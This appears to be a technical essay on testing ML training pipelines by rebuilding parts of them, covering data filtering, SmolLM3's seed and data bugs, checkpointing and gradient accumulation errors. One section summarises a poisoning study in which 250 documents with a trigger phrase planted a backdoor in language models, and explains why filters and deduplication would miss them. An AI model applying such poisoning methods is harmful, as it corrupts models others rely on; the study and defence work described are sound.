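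A tester can check recall by planting 1,000 documents that the filter should remove and counting how many remain. With a recall of 98%, about 20 should remain, and with 95%, about 50. This is much easier than reading a random sample of the remaining text. In the example, only 100 of the 915,800 remaining documents are hazardous, so a reader would have to go through about 9,000 to find one. The planted documents can deal with a harmless subject, with a matching word list, so that nobody has to pass dangerous text around for a test.

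### When 250 documents are enough

Even a tiny share of the training data can matter if someone designed it to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger appeared but write normally otherwise.

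A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens.

This is a problem for anyone who grades a rebuilt pipeline by percentage agreement. Two versions could agree on 99.9999% of 410 million documents and still disagree on 410 of them, so the examiners need to look at the documents on which the versions differ.

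The figure of 250 should not be used as the number of hazardous documents that a filter may safely miss, because an attacker writes every poisoned document to teach the same association, while biology papers that slip through by accident contain many different facts. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In a related experiment, more training on clean text weakened the backdoor. A perfect rebuild of the biology filter would not have stopped the attack, because random tokens would rarely spell out terms from its list. A search for exact copies would also have missed the poisoned documents, since no two were the same.

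The evidence on accidental misses is mixed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep Spanish out of a 64-million-weight model trained on short stories in English and Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They also found filtering very sensitive to wrong labels, but a poor classifier could still make a good filter if they lowered its threshold to remove more text and trained for long enough. All these models are tiny by current standards. Until someone repeats the work at a larger scale, a rebuild test should set a strict standard for recall and a looser one for how much harmless text the filter removes.

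### The seven steps of a data pipeline

Filtering is one of seven steps between a website and the sequences of tokens that a model trains on.

| Step | What people would rebuild | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The program that reads pages from a web archive and records their source | Page counts and checksums match the archive |
| Extract | The code that turns a web page into plain text | Its output matches pages that people have cleaned by hand, including tables and unusual characters |
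| Deduplicate | The code that finds identical and nearly identical documents | Planted copies disappear, and similar but distinct documents stay |
| Filter | The word search, the thresholds and the order of the stages | It makes the reference version's decision on every stored document, and planted hazardous documents disappear |
| Mix | The code that draws text from each source | The shares, counted in tokens, match the recipe |
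| Shuffle | The code that puts documents in random order | No document is missing or repeated, and the same random seed gives the same order |
| Pack | The code that joins tokenized documents into sequences of a fixed length | Unpacking returns every document, with its boundaries in the right places |

For deduplication, the specification has to define "nearly identical". One common measure breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number of different runs in both:

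J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"The ferry leaves at nine" and "The ferry leaves at ten" share two of their four distinct three-word runs, so J is 0.5. A pipeline that treats sentences as copies when J is above 0.8 keeps both. If the limit is 0.4, it deletes one, and the model may never learn about that departure. Comparing every pair among 410 million documents would take about 84 quadrillion comparisons, so large pipelines usually estimate J from short fingerprints, and the check must allow for a few errors.

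People could not sensibly recreate some parts of the filter for a test. A model chose the listed terms and labelled some of the classifier's training examples, and it is unrealistic to expect engineers to read 15,231 papers. The test should supply the word list and the classifier's weights as frozen files, like the tokenizer's vocabulary, and have people rewrite the code that applies them. This also solves most of the problem of change, because a laboratory can update the list every week without making the test out of date. Biologists could separately check whether the list still reflects the policy by labelling a few hundred documents themselves.

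Mixing data sources is easy to get wrong. In the annealing data of O'Brien and colleagues, web pages supplied 50% of the tokens and academic papers 23%. The average web page had about 1,220 tokens and the average paper entry about 370. If an engineer mistook the recipe's percentages for shares of documents, web pages would supply about 76% of the tokens and papers about 10%. Every document would still be genuine and training would run normally. The recipe may also change during a run, so people should check it at every stage. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, for example, describes a model trained in three stages with changing proportions of web text, mathematics and code.

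### The missing system messages

Hugging Face also had a data fault while turning SmolLM3 into a chat model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the early chat models completely ignored system messages, which are instructions at the start of a conversation, such as to speak like a pirate, even though the models' benchmark scores looked fine.

The cause was a bug in the code that prepared conversations for fine-tuning, which set the custom instructions field to None, Python's value for "nothing", in every training example. The chat template then inserted a default message describing the model as a helpful assistant named SmolLM. Each conversation still looked complete, but a reply in a vampire's voice, for example, now followed an instruction that didn't mention a vampire. The models tended to switch character at random mid-conversation.

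About 64% of the examples (61,433 of 96,555) came from two collections that relied on this field for their characters. Counting the filled fields before and after processing would have exposed the bug at once. Instead, the engineers found it only by chatting with the model. The benchmarks never revealed it, and Hugging Face reports that fixing it had no effect on the scores.

Together with the poisoning study, this suggests that an examiner can't judge a data fault by how much text it affects or by the benchmarks engineers usually run.

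### Rebuild the filter and the mix, or everything?

There is a good case for rebuilding only the filtering and mixing code. It contains the laboratory's own decisions about what its model should learn, and outsiders are unlikely to find faults in it. The code is also fairly short, and people can check it without training a model. O'Brien and colleagues divided their work in much the same way. They started from a public web corpus that another company had already deduplicated, then did the filtering and mixing themselves.

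Hugging Face makes a more general argument against rebuilding everything. Its engineers write that training frameworks exist because people already understand the basics, and that "endlessly reinventing them is a poor use of time". But they are discussing how to get research done. They also concede that writing a difficult algorithm from scratch once, which is roughly what a rebuild test requires, is an excellent way to learn.

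The strongest evidence for a wider test is Hugging Face's own bug, which was in neither the filter nor the mixing code. Faults can also arise between steps. For example, the biology word list includes "interleukin 1β", and a correct filter will not find that term if the extraction code turns the Greek letter into a question mark. People who tested the filter only on neatly typed examples would not notice the problem, and the filter would miss documents in real use.

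Newer methods make it harder to say where the filter ends. Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, in one version by keeping the medical tokens in the input but leaving them out of the loss. Removing the tokens entirely hurt their largest model's predictions of medical text about as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. But the labels must stay attached to the right tokens all the way into the training program. If packing shifted the labels by one position, the program would mask the wrong tokens without crashing.

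Shilov and colleagues move even more of the safeguard into training. Their method lets text labelled as dangerous change only a small set of weights, which engineers set to zero at the end. *DETER* (2026) examines whether the text that a filter would discard can instead make a model harder to fine-tune on the dangerous subject. A laboratory that adopted any of these methods would have to include part of its training code in the rebuild to test the whole safeguard.

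For an ordinary document filter, the better choice is to rebuild the filtering and mixing code, plus any in-house code that formats conversations, and to run a boundary check across all seven steps. For the check, people could send 1,000 marked documents through the real pipeline, including web pages with Greek letters, near-copies, planted hazards and conversations with system messages, then decode and read the packed sequences that come out. This needs no training run and would have caught the missing messages. Extraction and deduplication can stay outside the rebuild if the laboratory uses public tools that many others rely on. If it wrote its own, the rebuild should include them too.

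## SmolLM3: a parallelism error found after one trillion tokens

Hugging Face lost two days of training on SmolLM3 to an error in the parallelism code. It planned to train the model, which has three billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens in about a month, using 384 H100 GPUs. After about one trillion tokens, the engineers discovered that pairs of GPUs had started with the same random numbers when they should have had different ones. They fixed the error and restarted training from the beginning.

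At about 14,000 tokens a second per GPU, training on a trillion tokens takes a little over two days, or roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. At nanochat's rental rate of about $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $60,000.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same change to their weights. SmolLM3 was trained with 192 copies, each processing three sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, for a total of about 2.4 million tokens.

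Tensor parallelism splits each large weight matrix across a group of GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and a collective operation combines the parts. Hugging Face estimated that training would use up to 74 GB of memory on one GPU, close to the H100's limit of 80 GB, so it split each copy of the model across two GPUs. It kept each pair inside one machine, where the links between GPUs are about 18 times as fast as the links between machines.

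Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One GPU might hold the first half of the blocks and pass its results to another GPU that holds the rest. Some GPUs then have to wait for others to finish, and Hugging Face found this too slow for such a small model.

Parallel code can be correct on one GPU and wrong on two. The blogger ezyang gives the example of a program that adds up a row of numbers. One GPU holding the whole row computes the total, but two GPUs holding half each compute partial totals, so the programmer has to add a step that combines them. Without that step, the program gives wrong results on two GPUs without an error message.

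### Two halves from one seed

Before training starts, the program fills the weight matrices with random numbers. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. In SmolLM3, each GPU in a pair created its own half of every split matrix. Nanotron, Hugging Face's training framework, gave both GPUs the same seed, so both halves contained the same numbers.

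A tiny feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, shows the effect. It computes

h = f(Ax), y = Bh

where x is the input, f turns negative numbers into zero, and h is a list of intermediate results called hidden numbers. Suppose x is (3, 1) and there are four hidden numbers, two on each GPU. Each GPU holds two rows of A and the two matching columns of B.

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 with its own seed | GPU 1 with GPU 0's seed |
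|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (1, −1) and (0, 1) | (2, −3) and (−1, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Hidden numbers | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Columns of B | (1, −1) and (2, 1) | (1, 2) and (1, 0) | (1, −1) and (2, 1) |
| Part of the output | (4, −1) | (3, 6) | (4, −1) |

A collective sum then adds the two parts. The output is (7, 5) with separate seeds. With a shared seed, the second GPU computes the same part as GPU 0, so the output is (8, −2), twice GPU 0's part.

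At the start of training, the block's output is also typically √2, or about 1.4, times as large as intended. If two independent halves each have variance σ², their sum has variance 2σ², but doubling one half gives a variance of 4σ².

### Would the halves have stayed identical?

Hugging Face reports that the shared seed correlated the starting weights and made the model learn less efficiently. It does not say whether the halves remained identical during training. The derivation that follows is not from Hugging Face.

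Call the two halves (A₀, B₀) and (A₁, B₁). The block computes

y = B₀f(A₀x) + B₁f(A₁x)

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Both GPUs receive the same g, because y is the sum of their work. For either half i, the gradients of the weights are

∂L/∂Bᵢ = g f(Aᵢx)ᵀ
∂L/∂Aᵢ = [(Bᵢᵀg) ⊙ f′(Aᵢx)] xᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If A₀ = A₁ and B₀ = B₁, then both halves get the same gradients. Adam's running averages start at zero on both GPUs, so they stay equal too, and the optimizer makes the same change to both halves. The same reasoning applies at the next step and every later one. In exact arithmetic, the block remains two copies of a block half as wide, however long the training lasts.

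The argument also applies to attention, which consists of several independent parts called heads. If two GPUs each hold half of the heads, every head has an identical copy on the other GPU. The argument does not apply to a table of token weights that the GPUs divide by token number. The shared seed gives pairs of unrelated tokens the same starting weights, but the tokens occur in different places in the text, so their weights soon diverge.

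GPUs round their results, which could break the symmetry between the halves. The 192 copies add up their gradients separately for each half, and if the two sums run in different orders, the last digits may differ. Training could then enlarge the differences or shrink them. A model with duplicated halves has about 1.5 billion distinct weights, which fits Hugging Face's observation that SmolLM3 was performing much like its 1.7-billion-weight predecessor. This suggests that the halves stayed duplicated but doesn't prove it. Anyone with the abandoned checkpoint could check by subtracting one half from the other.

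### Why the loss looked normal

The loss fell because even a model with duplicated weights can learn. Nobody knew what the loss of a correct SmolLM3 should be at that point, so the engineers had no reason to think the loss they saw was too high. Training also ran at normal speed, because both GPUs did their full share of arithmetic.

Before the main run, Hugging Face had run many shorter experiments on a three-billion-parameter model, also using tensor parallelism. The results had made sense, probably because all the experiments had the same fault, so comparisons between designs still showed which was better.

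Hugging Face discovered the problem by comparing SmolLM3's benchmark scores with those of checkpoints saved during the training of SmolLM2, its 1.7-billion-weight predecessor. SmolLM3 was larger and had better data, but it scored worse after the same number of tokens. The engineers had already tested every change to the design and the data, so they suspected the training framework. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had not needed because it fitted on one GPU.

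The SmolLM3 team then trained a 1.7-billion-weight model twice with SmolLM3's recipe, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The parallel version had a higher loss and lower scores. By comparing the two versions' weights, the team traced the problem to the random seed, and they fixed it by adding each GPU's number within its pair to the seed. With that change, the two versions matched.

Hugging Face found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the poor scores. By comparison, diagnosing a difficult failure on another company's training platform took 34.7 hours on average, according to a study cited in *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face had built Nanotron itself, which probably helped, although its engineers had also overlooked the seed for a long time. A laboratory without a comparable earlier model might have finished the whole run without noticing the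 fault. Comparing the two halves of one matrix before the first training step would have revealed the error in seconds.

Giving every GPU a different seed for all random operations would create another fault. AWS's *The SageMaker Distributed Model Parallelism Library Configuration Tips and Pitfalls* tells users to seed the data pipeline so that all GPUs sharing one copy of the model see the data in the same order. Otherwise, the GPUs would add together partial results computed from different text.

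| Random choice | GPUs that share one copy of the model | Matching GPUs in different copies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of a split matrix | Must differ | Must be the same |
| Selection and order of text | Must be the same | Must differ |

### The slow dataloader

SmolLM3 had three other problems before the engineers found the seed error, and two of them were in the dataloader, the code that sends batches of tokens to the GPUs. Within hours of the first launch, training speed dropped sharply, partly because a shared storage system kept moving pieces of the 24-terabyte dataset to slower storage. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own disks, but the speed still dropped at intervals.

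They could reproduce these drops on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. Then they varied the planned length of the run and found that the drops were small with 32,000 steps and severe with 3.2 million. The dataloader was building one huge index that grew with the number of steps. The earlier experiments had been too short to reveal this.

Hugging Face replaced the dataloader with the one from SmolLM2. The speed recovered, but the loss became noisier because the replacement read consecutive sequences from the same document, so one long, poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The engineers recognised the pattern from a shuffling bug they had dealt with years before. They fixed it by shuffling the tokenized sequences on disk, which took about an hour.

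A slow run is easy to notice, and the engineers began work on it the same day. Their quick fix introduced a second fault that was harder to notice, which they identified partly from memory. Engineers who no longer work on such code would gradually lose that kind of memory.

Both dataloader faults are easy to test for, and neither test needs a trained model. An engineer can create the dataloader with the full planned number of steps, draw a few thousand batches and monitor memory use. She can also label each sequence with its source document and count how many sequences in each batch come from the same document.

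### The parallel layer as a rebuild task

No team could sensibly rebuild a whole training framework for a test. Hugging Face puts the core of Nanotron at about 15,000 lines. For the core of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's framework, it cites a figure of 93,000 from the technical report on TorchTitan, another training framework. A better task is to give engineers a simple transformer block that runs on one GPU and ask them to write a tensor-parallel version for two and four GPUs. They could use PyTorch and NCCL's collective operations, but no library of finished parallel layers. The examiners would check four things:

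1. **Starting weights.** The specification tells the engineers to create each full matrix from one seed and then cut it into pieces. Put back together, the pieces must equal the single-GPU matrix exactly.
2. **Outputs.** Both versions receive the same input and must give the same output within a tolerance.
3. **Gradients.** Every weight's gradient must match, and so must the gradient that the block passes back to earlier blocks.
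4. **Updated weights.** The weights must still match after several optimizer steps.

The check on starting weights would catch SmolLM3's fault directly. That check is easy to leave out because a differential test usually begins by loading the same weights into both versions. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this when it compares distributed training with a single-GPU reference. On its own, the tool would probably have missed the shared seed.

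Checking gradients matters because a block can give correct outputs and still pass the wrong gradient backwards. In the example with separate seeds, if g, the gradient at the output, is (1, 0), GPU 0 computes (1, 1) as its part of the gradient for x, and GPU 1 computes (2, −3). The correct gradient is their sum, (3, −2). If the engineer forgets the collective sum in the backward calculation, the output is still (7, 5) and the loss at that step is still right, but the earlier blocks learn from incomplete gradients.

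Choosing the tolerance takes some care. For each group of weights, Wen and colleagues calculate the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the code under test, g_ref is the gradient from the reference, and ‖ ‖ is the size of a list of numbers. They measure how much s varies between two identical runs, and how much it changes when the reference uses a 16-bit format instead of a 32-bit one. The code fails if s is more than four times the larger of these values. If they were 0.001 and 0.003, for example, the limit would be 0.012. A gradient twice the correct size gives s = 1 and fails clearly.

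Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Wen and colleagues put that fault into a copy of the data and confirm that their check finds it. Examiners could test their own checks the same way, by introducing a shared random seed, a missing sum and a sum performed twice.

Jiang and colleagues show how much time this kind of comparison can save. An old Megatron-LM bug made the model look up the wrong weights for some tokens under tensor parallelism. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. Their tool found the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the intermediate results of a single step.

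They also provide evidence that such faults are common. Their tool found all 11 known silent bugs that they had reproduced in Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, then found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. The 11 don't give a fair detection rate, because the team chose bugs it could reproduce. Wen and colleagues at Amazon found 61 problems in three training frameworks, 32 of them silent, although these cover the whole training process, not just parallelism. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks a model before training starts. The tool could not detect 15 of 18 silent training errors in another team's collection, because they came from distributed training, data loading and other code around the model.

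These figures are a good reason to include parallelism in a rebuild test. The mathematics of splitting a matrix also changes slowly, so one specification should last for years. But a test with a small model on four GPUs will miss some faults, such as those that depend on memory pressure, the timing of exchanges between many machines, or errors that build up over many steps. Wen and colleagues therefore also run the complete training recipe for 100 steps, and a laboratory could add a similar run as a boundary check on its real framework.

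### What a checkpoint has to contain

Hugging Face's third launch worked, and only occasional machine failures interrupted the run. After each failure, the program had to continue from a checkpoint, so a fault in the checkpointing code could have damaged the model again.

A checkpoint needs at least five things.

| Saved state | What happens if the program does not restore it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training starts again from random numbers |
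| The optimizer's averages and step count | The first updates have the wrong size |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | The learning rate is too high or too low |
| State of the random-number generators | Later random choices differ from those in the original run |
| Position in the data | The model sees some text twice or misses some |

Only missing weights would be obvious. A model trained on the same text again may even have a lower loss than it should, because it has already learned from that text.

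A partly restored optimizer can be worse than a fresh one. Adam's usual constants are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If its running averages m and v are both zero, the next gradient g gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², so m/√v has a magnitude of about 3.2. Adam normally corrects for this during its first steps, by an amount that depends on the step count. A program that restores a late step count but not the averages applies almost no correction, so its next update moves nearly every weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate, regardless of gradient size.

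An error in the learning-rate schedule can be just as hard to notice. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with a learning rate that rose to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over 8,000 steps and then fell gradually over 1.2 million. Halfway through, the rate should have been about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the training program lost its step count at that point, it would restart the schedule and, 8,000 steps later, be training at about twice the correct rate.

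Some projects have to save more. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a small model for recognising plant diseases, also lists the scaling factor for 16-bit arithmetic, a running average of the weights and a fingerprint of the settings. Its program writes each checkpoint to a temporary file and renames it when complete, so a crash during saving cannot leave a partial checkpoint that looks valid.

Restoring saved state in the wrong order can also cause a fault. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a resumed run in which the checkpoint contained the right information and the program restored its random-number generators, but the inference engine then started up and reseeded some of them. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, lists items in Nanotron's public tracker titled "Load random states from checkpoint" and "Learning rate restart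 broken". These problems concern two of the five items in the table, though the titles alone do not show how serious they were.

### The resume test

The acceptance check for checkpointing is to train a small model for 20 steps without stopping, then repeat the run but stop it after step 10. A new process loads the checkpoint and continues to step 20. The weights, the optimizer's averages and the next batch of data should be identical in both runs.

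Comparing loss curves is too weak a test, because two curves can overlap while the weights differ. *ZOCheck* (2026) compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the weights after every step. Runs with one and three failures exactly matched an uninterrupted run. The project used a simple training method without Adam's running averages, so an exact match was easier to achieve than in ordinary training.

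Wen and colleagues use a quicker check that compares, bit by bit, the state on every GPU just after saving and just after loading. When they load a released model, they first fill every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loading code skips is obvious. But comparing saved and loaded state may not reveal that somebody left an item off the list. The 20-step test can reveal this if the item affects the later steps. The test should therefore stop training partway through a pass over the data and while the learning rate is changing.

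Exact equality also requires the GPUs to give the same result every time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that engineers at Meta had to turn off a fast version of attention and some automatic tuning to achieve this. The strict test therefore runs slightly different code from the real training run. A second test with the normal settings and a small tolerance would cover the code that the strict test skips.

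On the last day of training StarCoder, an earlier model, a cleanup command left over from old speed tests deleted Hugging Face's entire checkpoint folder. The command ran only when a job finished normally, so the earlier restarts had never triggered it. A saved copy from the previous day limited the loss to one day of training. The resume test should therefore let the job run to its normal end and confirm that the checkpoints are still there.

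### How often large runs stop

Meta's Llama 3 run is the best-known example. In 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs, it had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

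Later systems lose less time at similar or larger scales. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

The old recovery method, stopping and restarting every GPU after a failure, becomes impractical at around 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, and each restart took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. They therefore divided the GPUs into large groups, each with a complete copy of the model, so that when a GPU fails, only its group stops. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the useful time to 80%.

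To rejoin, a recovering group copies the latest state from a healthy group while the others continue training. At the end of that step, it sends a gradient of zero. It then receives the same combined gradient as the other groups and makes the same update, so all groups have identical weights again.

With this method, an interrupted run no longer matches an uninterrupted one, because some steps use less text. The resume test still applies when the whole job restarts from a saved checkpoint. When only a single group recovers, a test must check that all groups end the step with the same weights and that the job trains on each batch exactly once. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant loss of quality in the final model, but extrapolated this from experiments on 256 GPUs.

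Automation handled most of the interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job. The exceptions were 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silently corrupted data, which engineers traced to seven machines. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. To find a fault like that, people need to know what correct training looks like. They can practise by rebuilding a parallel layer and comparing its numbers with a reference.

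For checkpointing, it is reasonable to have people rebuild the code that saves and restores one small training run, including the list of what to save, and to require that code to pass the 20-step test. Recovery across thousands of machines needs only a boundary check, part of which can run without GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues simulated a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors and found that the groups would take nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

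## The gradient accumulation error in common training libraries

The Trainer program in Hugging Face's Transformers library and many similar training programs averaged the loss wrongly. More than two years passed between the first known discovery of the error and a general fix. This weakens one argument for leaving popular training libraries out of a rebuild test, which is that thousands of other users would probably find their faults first.

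The error was in gradient accumulation, a way to train on a batch of text too large for a GPU's memory. The program splits the batch into pieces, computes the gradient for each piece and adds the gradients together before the optimizer updates the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

In October 2024 Benjamin Marie showed that training with gradient accumulation produced a higher loss than training without it. On 15 October, Daniel and Michael Han explained why in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). The Hans, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, credit a developer named Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021.

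The Unsloth developers traced the error to the step that divides the loss by the number of tokens. They kept the total batch at 16 sequences and varied the size of the pieces it was split into, from one sequence to all 16. More pieces always gave a higher loss, but all the loss curves matched when the developers removed the division. Researchers had already seen the effect when adding up the gradients in a 32-bit format, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding caused it.

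### Two ways to average a loss

Suppose there are G pieces, and piece i has nᵢ tokens that count towards the loss. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the losses on those tokens. The correct average over the batch is

L = (S₁ + … + S_G) / (n₁ + … + n_G)

The faulty programs averaged each piece first and then averaged the results:

L = (S₁/n₁ + … + S_G/n_G) / G

If one piece has 10 tokens with a loss of 2 each and another has 1,000 tokens with a loss of 1 each, the faulty formula gives (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.50, while the correct one gives (20 + 1,000) / 1,010, or about 1.01.

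The mistake also changes what the model learns. Under the faulty formula, each token in the short piece has a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long piece 1/2,000, so a token in the short piece affects the gradient 100 times as much. Every token should have a weight of 1/1,010.

When every piece has the same number of tokens, the two formulas agree, so a test on such data would not reveal the error. Daniel and Michael Han wrote that the error affected everyone's training, including pretraining. But pretraining programs usually pack text into sequences of equal length, so the error probably did the most damage in fine-tuning on conversations of very different lengths.

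Their proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token higher in short sequences. If the 10 tokens had a loss of 1 each and the 1,000 tokens a loss of 2 each, the faulty average would still be 1.50, but the correct one would be about 1.99. An engineer who looked only for an unexpectedly high loss could miss the error.

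The effect on finished models is unclear. The Unsloth developers fine-tuned a small set of added weights with and without accumulation and measured the distance between the resulting weights. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased, while rounding alone accounted for about 0.0068. They did not test whether the models gave worse answers.

### Why it lasted, and how Hugging Face fixed it

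Many people used the gradient accumulation code, but that did not ensure that a correct diagnosis reached someone who would fix it. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user looked at the right piece of code and asked whether the averaging was "plain wrong". Someone replied that it was the "natural extension" of a loss that is already an average. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, another user worked out the cause from two sequences of 7 and 10 tokens.

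Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that each model's default loss function averaged over whatever text it received. The Trainer passed it one piece of the batch at a time, so the function never had the token count for the whole batch. Hugging Face changed the function to add up the losses and divide by a total that the Trainer supplies. It published the explanation a day after Unsloth's post and says it shipped a fix in under 24 hours.

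The fix caused new problems. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 reported that the loss was much larger with gradient accumulation on. On machines with several GPUs, the new token count could end up on a different device from the loss and crash the program, according to the note on a later transformers fix, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` not being an integer*.

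In May 2026, transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the count again. A sequence of 10 tokens contains only nine predictions, because the model has nothing to predict the first token from. Dividing by 10 instead of nine makes the loss 10% too small, but for 1,000 tokens the error is only 0.1%. The note lists Claude Opus 4.7 as a co-author. Three months later, *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* repaired a related fault in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. If a loss combined two passes through the model, the library could scale the gradient from only one of them. With the batch split into four pieces, the other gradient would be four times too large.

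The correct formula stayed the same while the code around it changed repeatedly, so a specification for a rebuild test would have remained valid. The specification must state which average the laboratory wants, though. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, lets customers divide by tokens or by sequences. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, uses a formula, shown in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, that averages within each answer first. A token in a short answer is therefore meant to have more weight than one in a long answer. Whichever average the laboratory chooses, the result must not depend on where the program cuts the batch.

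To test this, engineers can process one batch whole, then in two uneven pieces and in four, and compare the gradients. One piece should contain no tokens that count towards the loss, because the faulty formula would divide zero by zero there. They should repeat the test on two GPUs with different numbers of tokens. If each GPU averages the loss over its own tokens and the program averages the two results, the same error occurs even without gradient accumulation.

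### An AdamW update by hand

The optimizer is even easier to specify. AdamW is a common version of Adam that also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, which engineers call weight decay. At step t it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − ηλw − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The third and fourth lines correct for the running averages starting at zero, and λ sets the strength of the decay. In this example, a weight starts at 2 and its first two gradients are 0.1 and −0.05, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and an ε small enough to ignore.

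| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| v | 0.00001 | 0.00001249 |
| m̂ | 0.1 | 0.02105 |
| √v̂ | 0.1 | 0.07905 |
| Weight decay, ηλw | 0.0002 | 0.00019988 |
| Gradient part, ηm̂/√v̂ | 0.001 | 0.000266 |
| New weight | 1.9988 | 1.998334 |

In the second step the gradient is negative, which on its own would raise the weight. The weight still falls, partly because m retains some of the first gradient.

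A one-step test is too short. At step 1 the corrections cancel β₁ and β₂, so m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g whatever the constants are. An engineer could use the wrong constants and still get 1.9988, but a second step would expose the error.

AdamW can also hide a fault in the gradients. If all the gradients for a weight are eight times too large, m̂ and √v̂ both grow eightfold and the update hardly changes. Wen and colleagues at Amazon found an error of this size in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the training framework split the model across eight GPUs, it summed one group of gradients twice. Engineers should therefore compare both the gradients before the optimizer uses them and the new weights afterwards. AdamW does not cancel the gradient accumulation error, because that error changes how much each text contributes to the gradient relative to the others.

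A specification must also give the number format. In the 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, the next number below 2 is 1.9921875, so the result of the first step, 1.9988, rounds back to 2 and the weight doesn't change. Wen and colleagues found this fault in practice with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. In their sample, 92% of the weights that a step should have changed kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format and update that copy.

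Even with these details, a specification for AdamW fits on a page. The code takes about a dozen lines, and an engineer can check it on an ordinary laptop.

### Muon needs the whole matrix

Muon, a newer optimizer that nanochat uses for most of its weight matrices, also takes little code on a single GPU. It keeps a running average of each matrix's gradients and approximately orthogonalizes it, making the rows nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length. This prevents a few strong directions in the gradient from dominating the update.

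AdamW treats every weight separately, so a GPU that holds half a matrix can update its half alone, but Muon's update to each row depends on the other rows. Suppose the averaged gradient has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Exact orthogonalization gives (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), but a GPU that held only the first row would leave it at (1, 0). A distributed Muon must therefore gather each matrix on one GPU or split the calculation with extra exchanges. Rebuilding that code mostly tests parallelism, and it requires a comparison with a single-GPU version.

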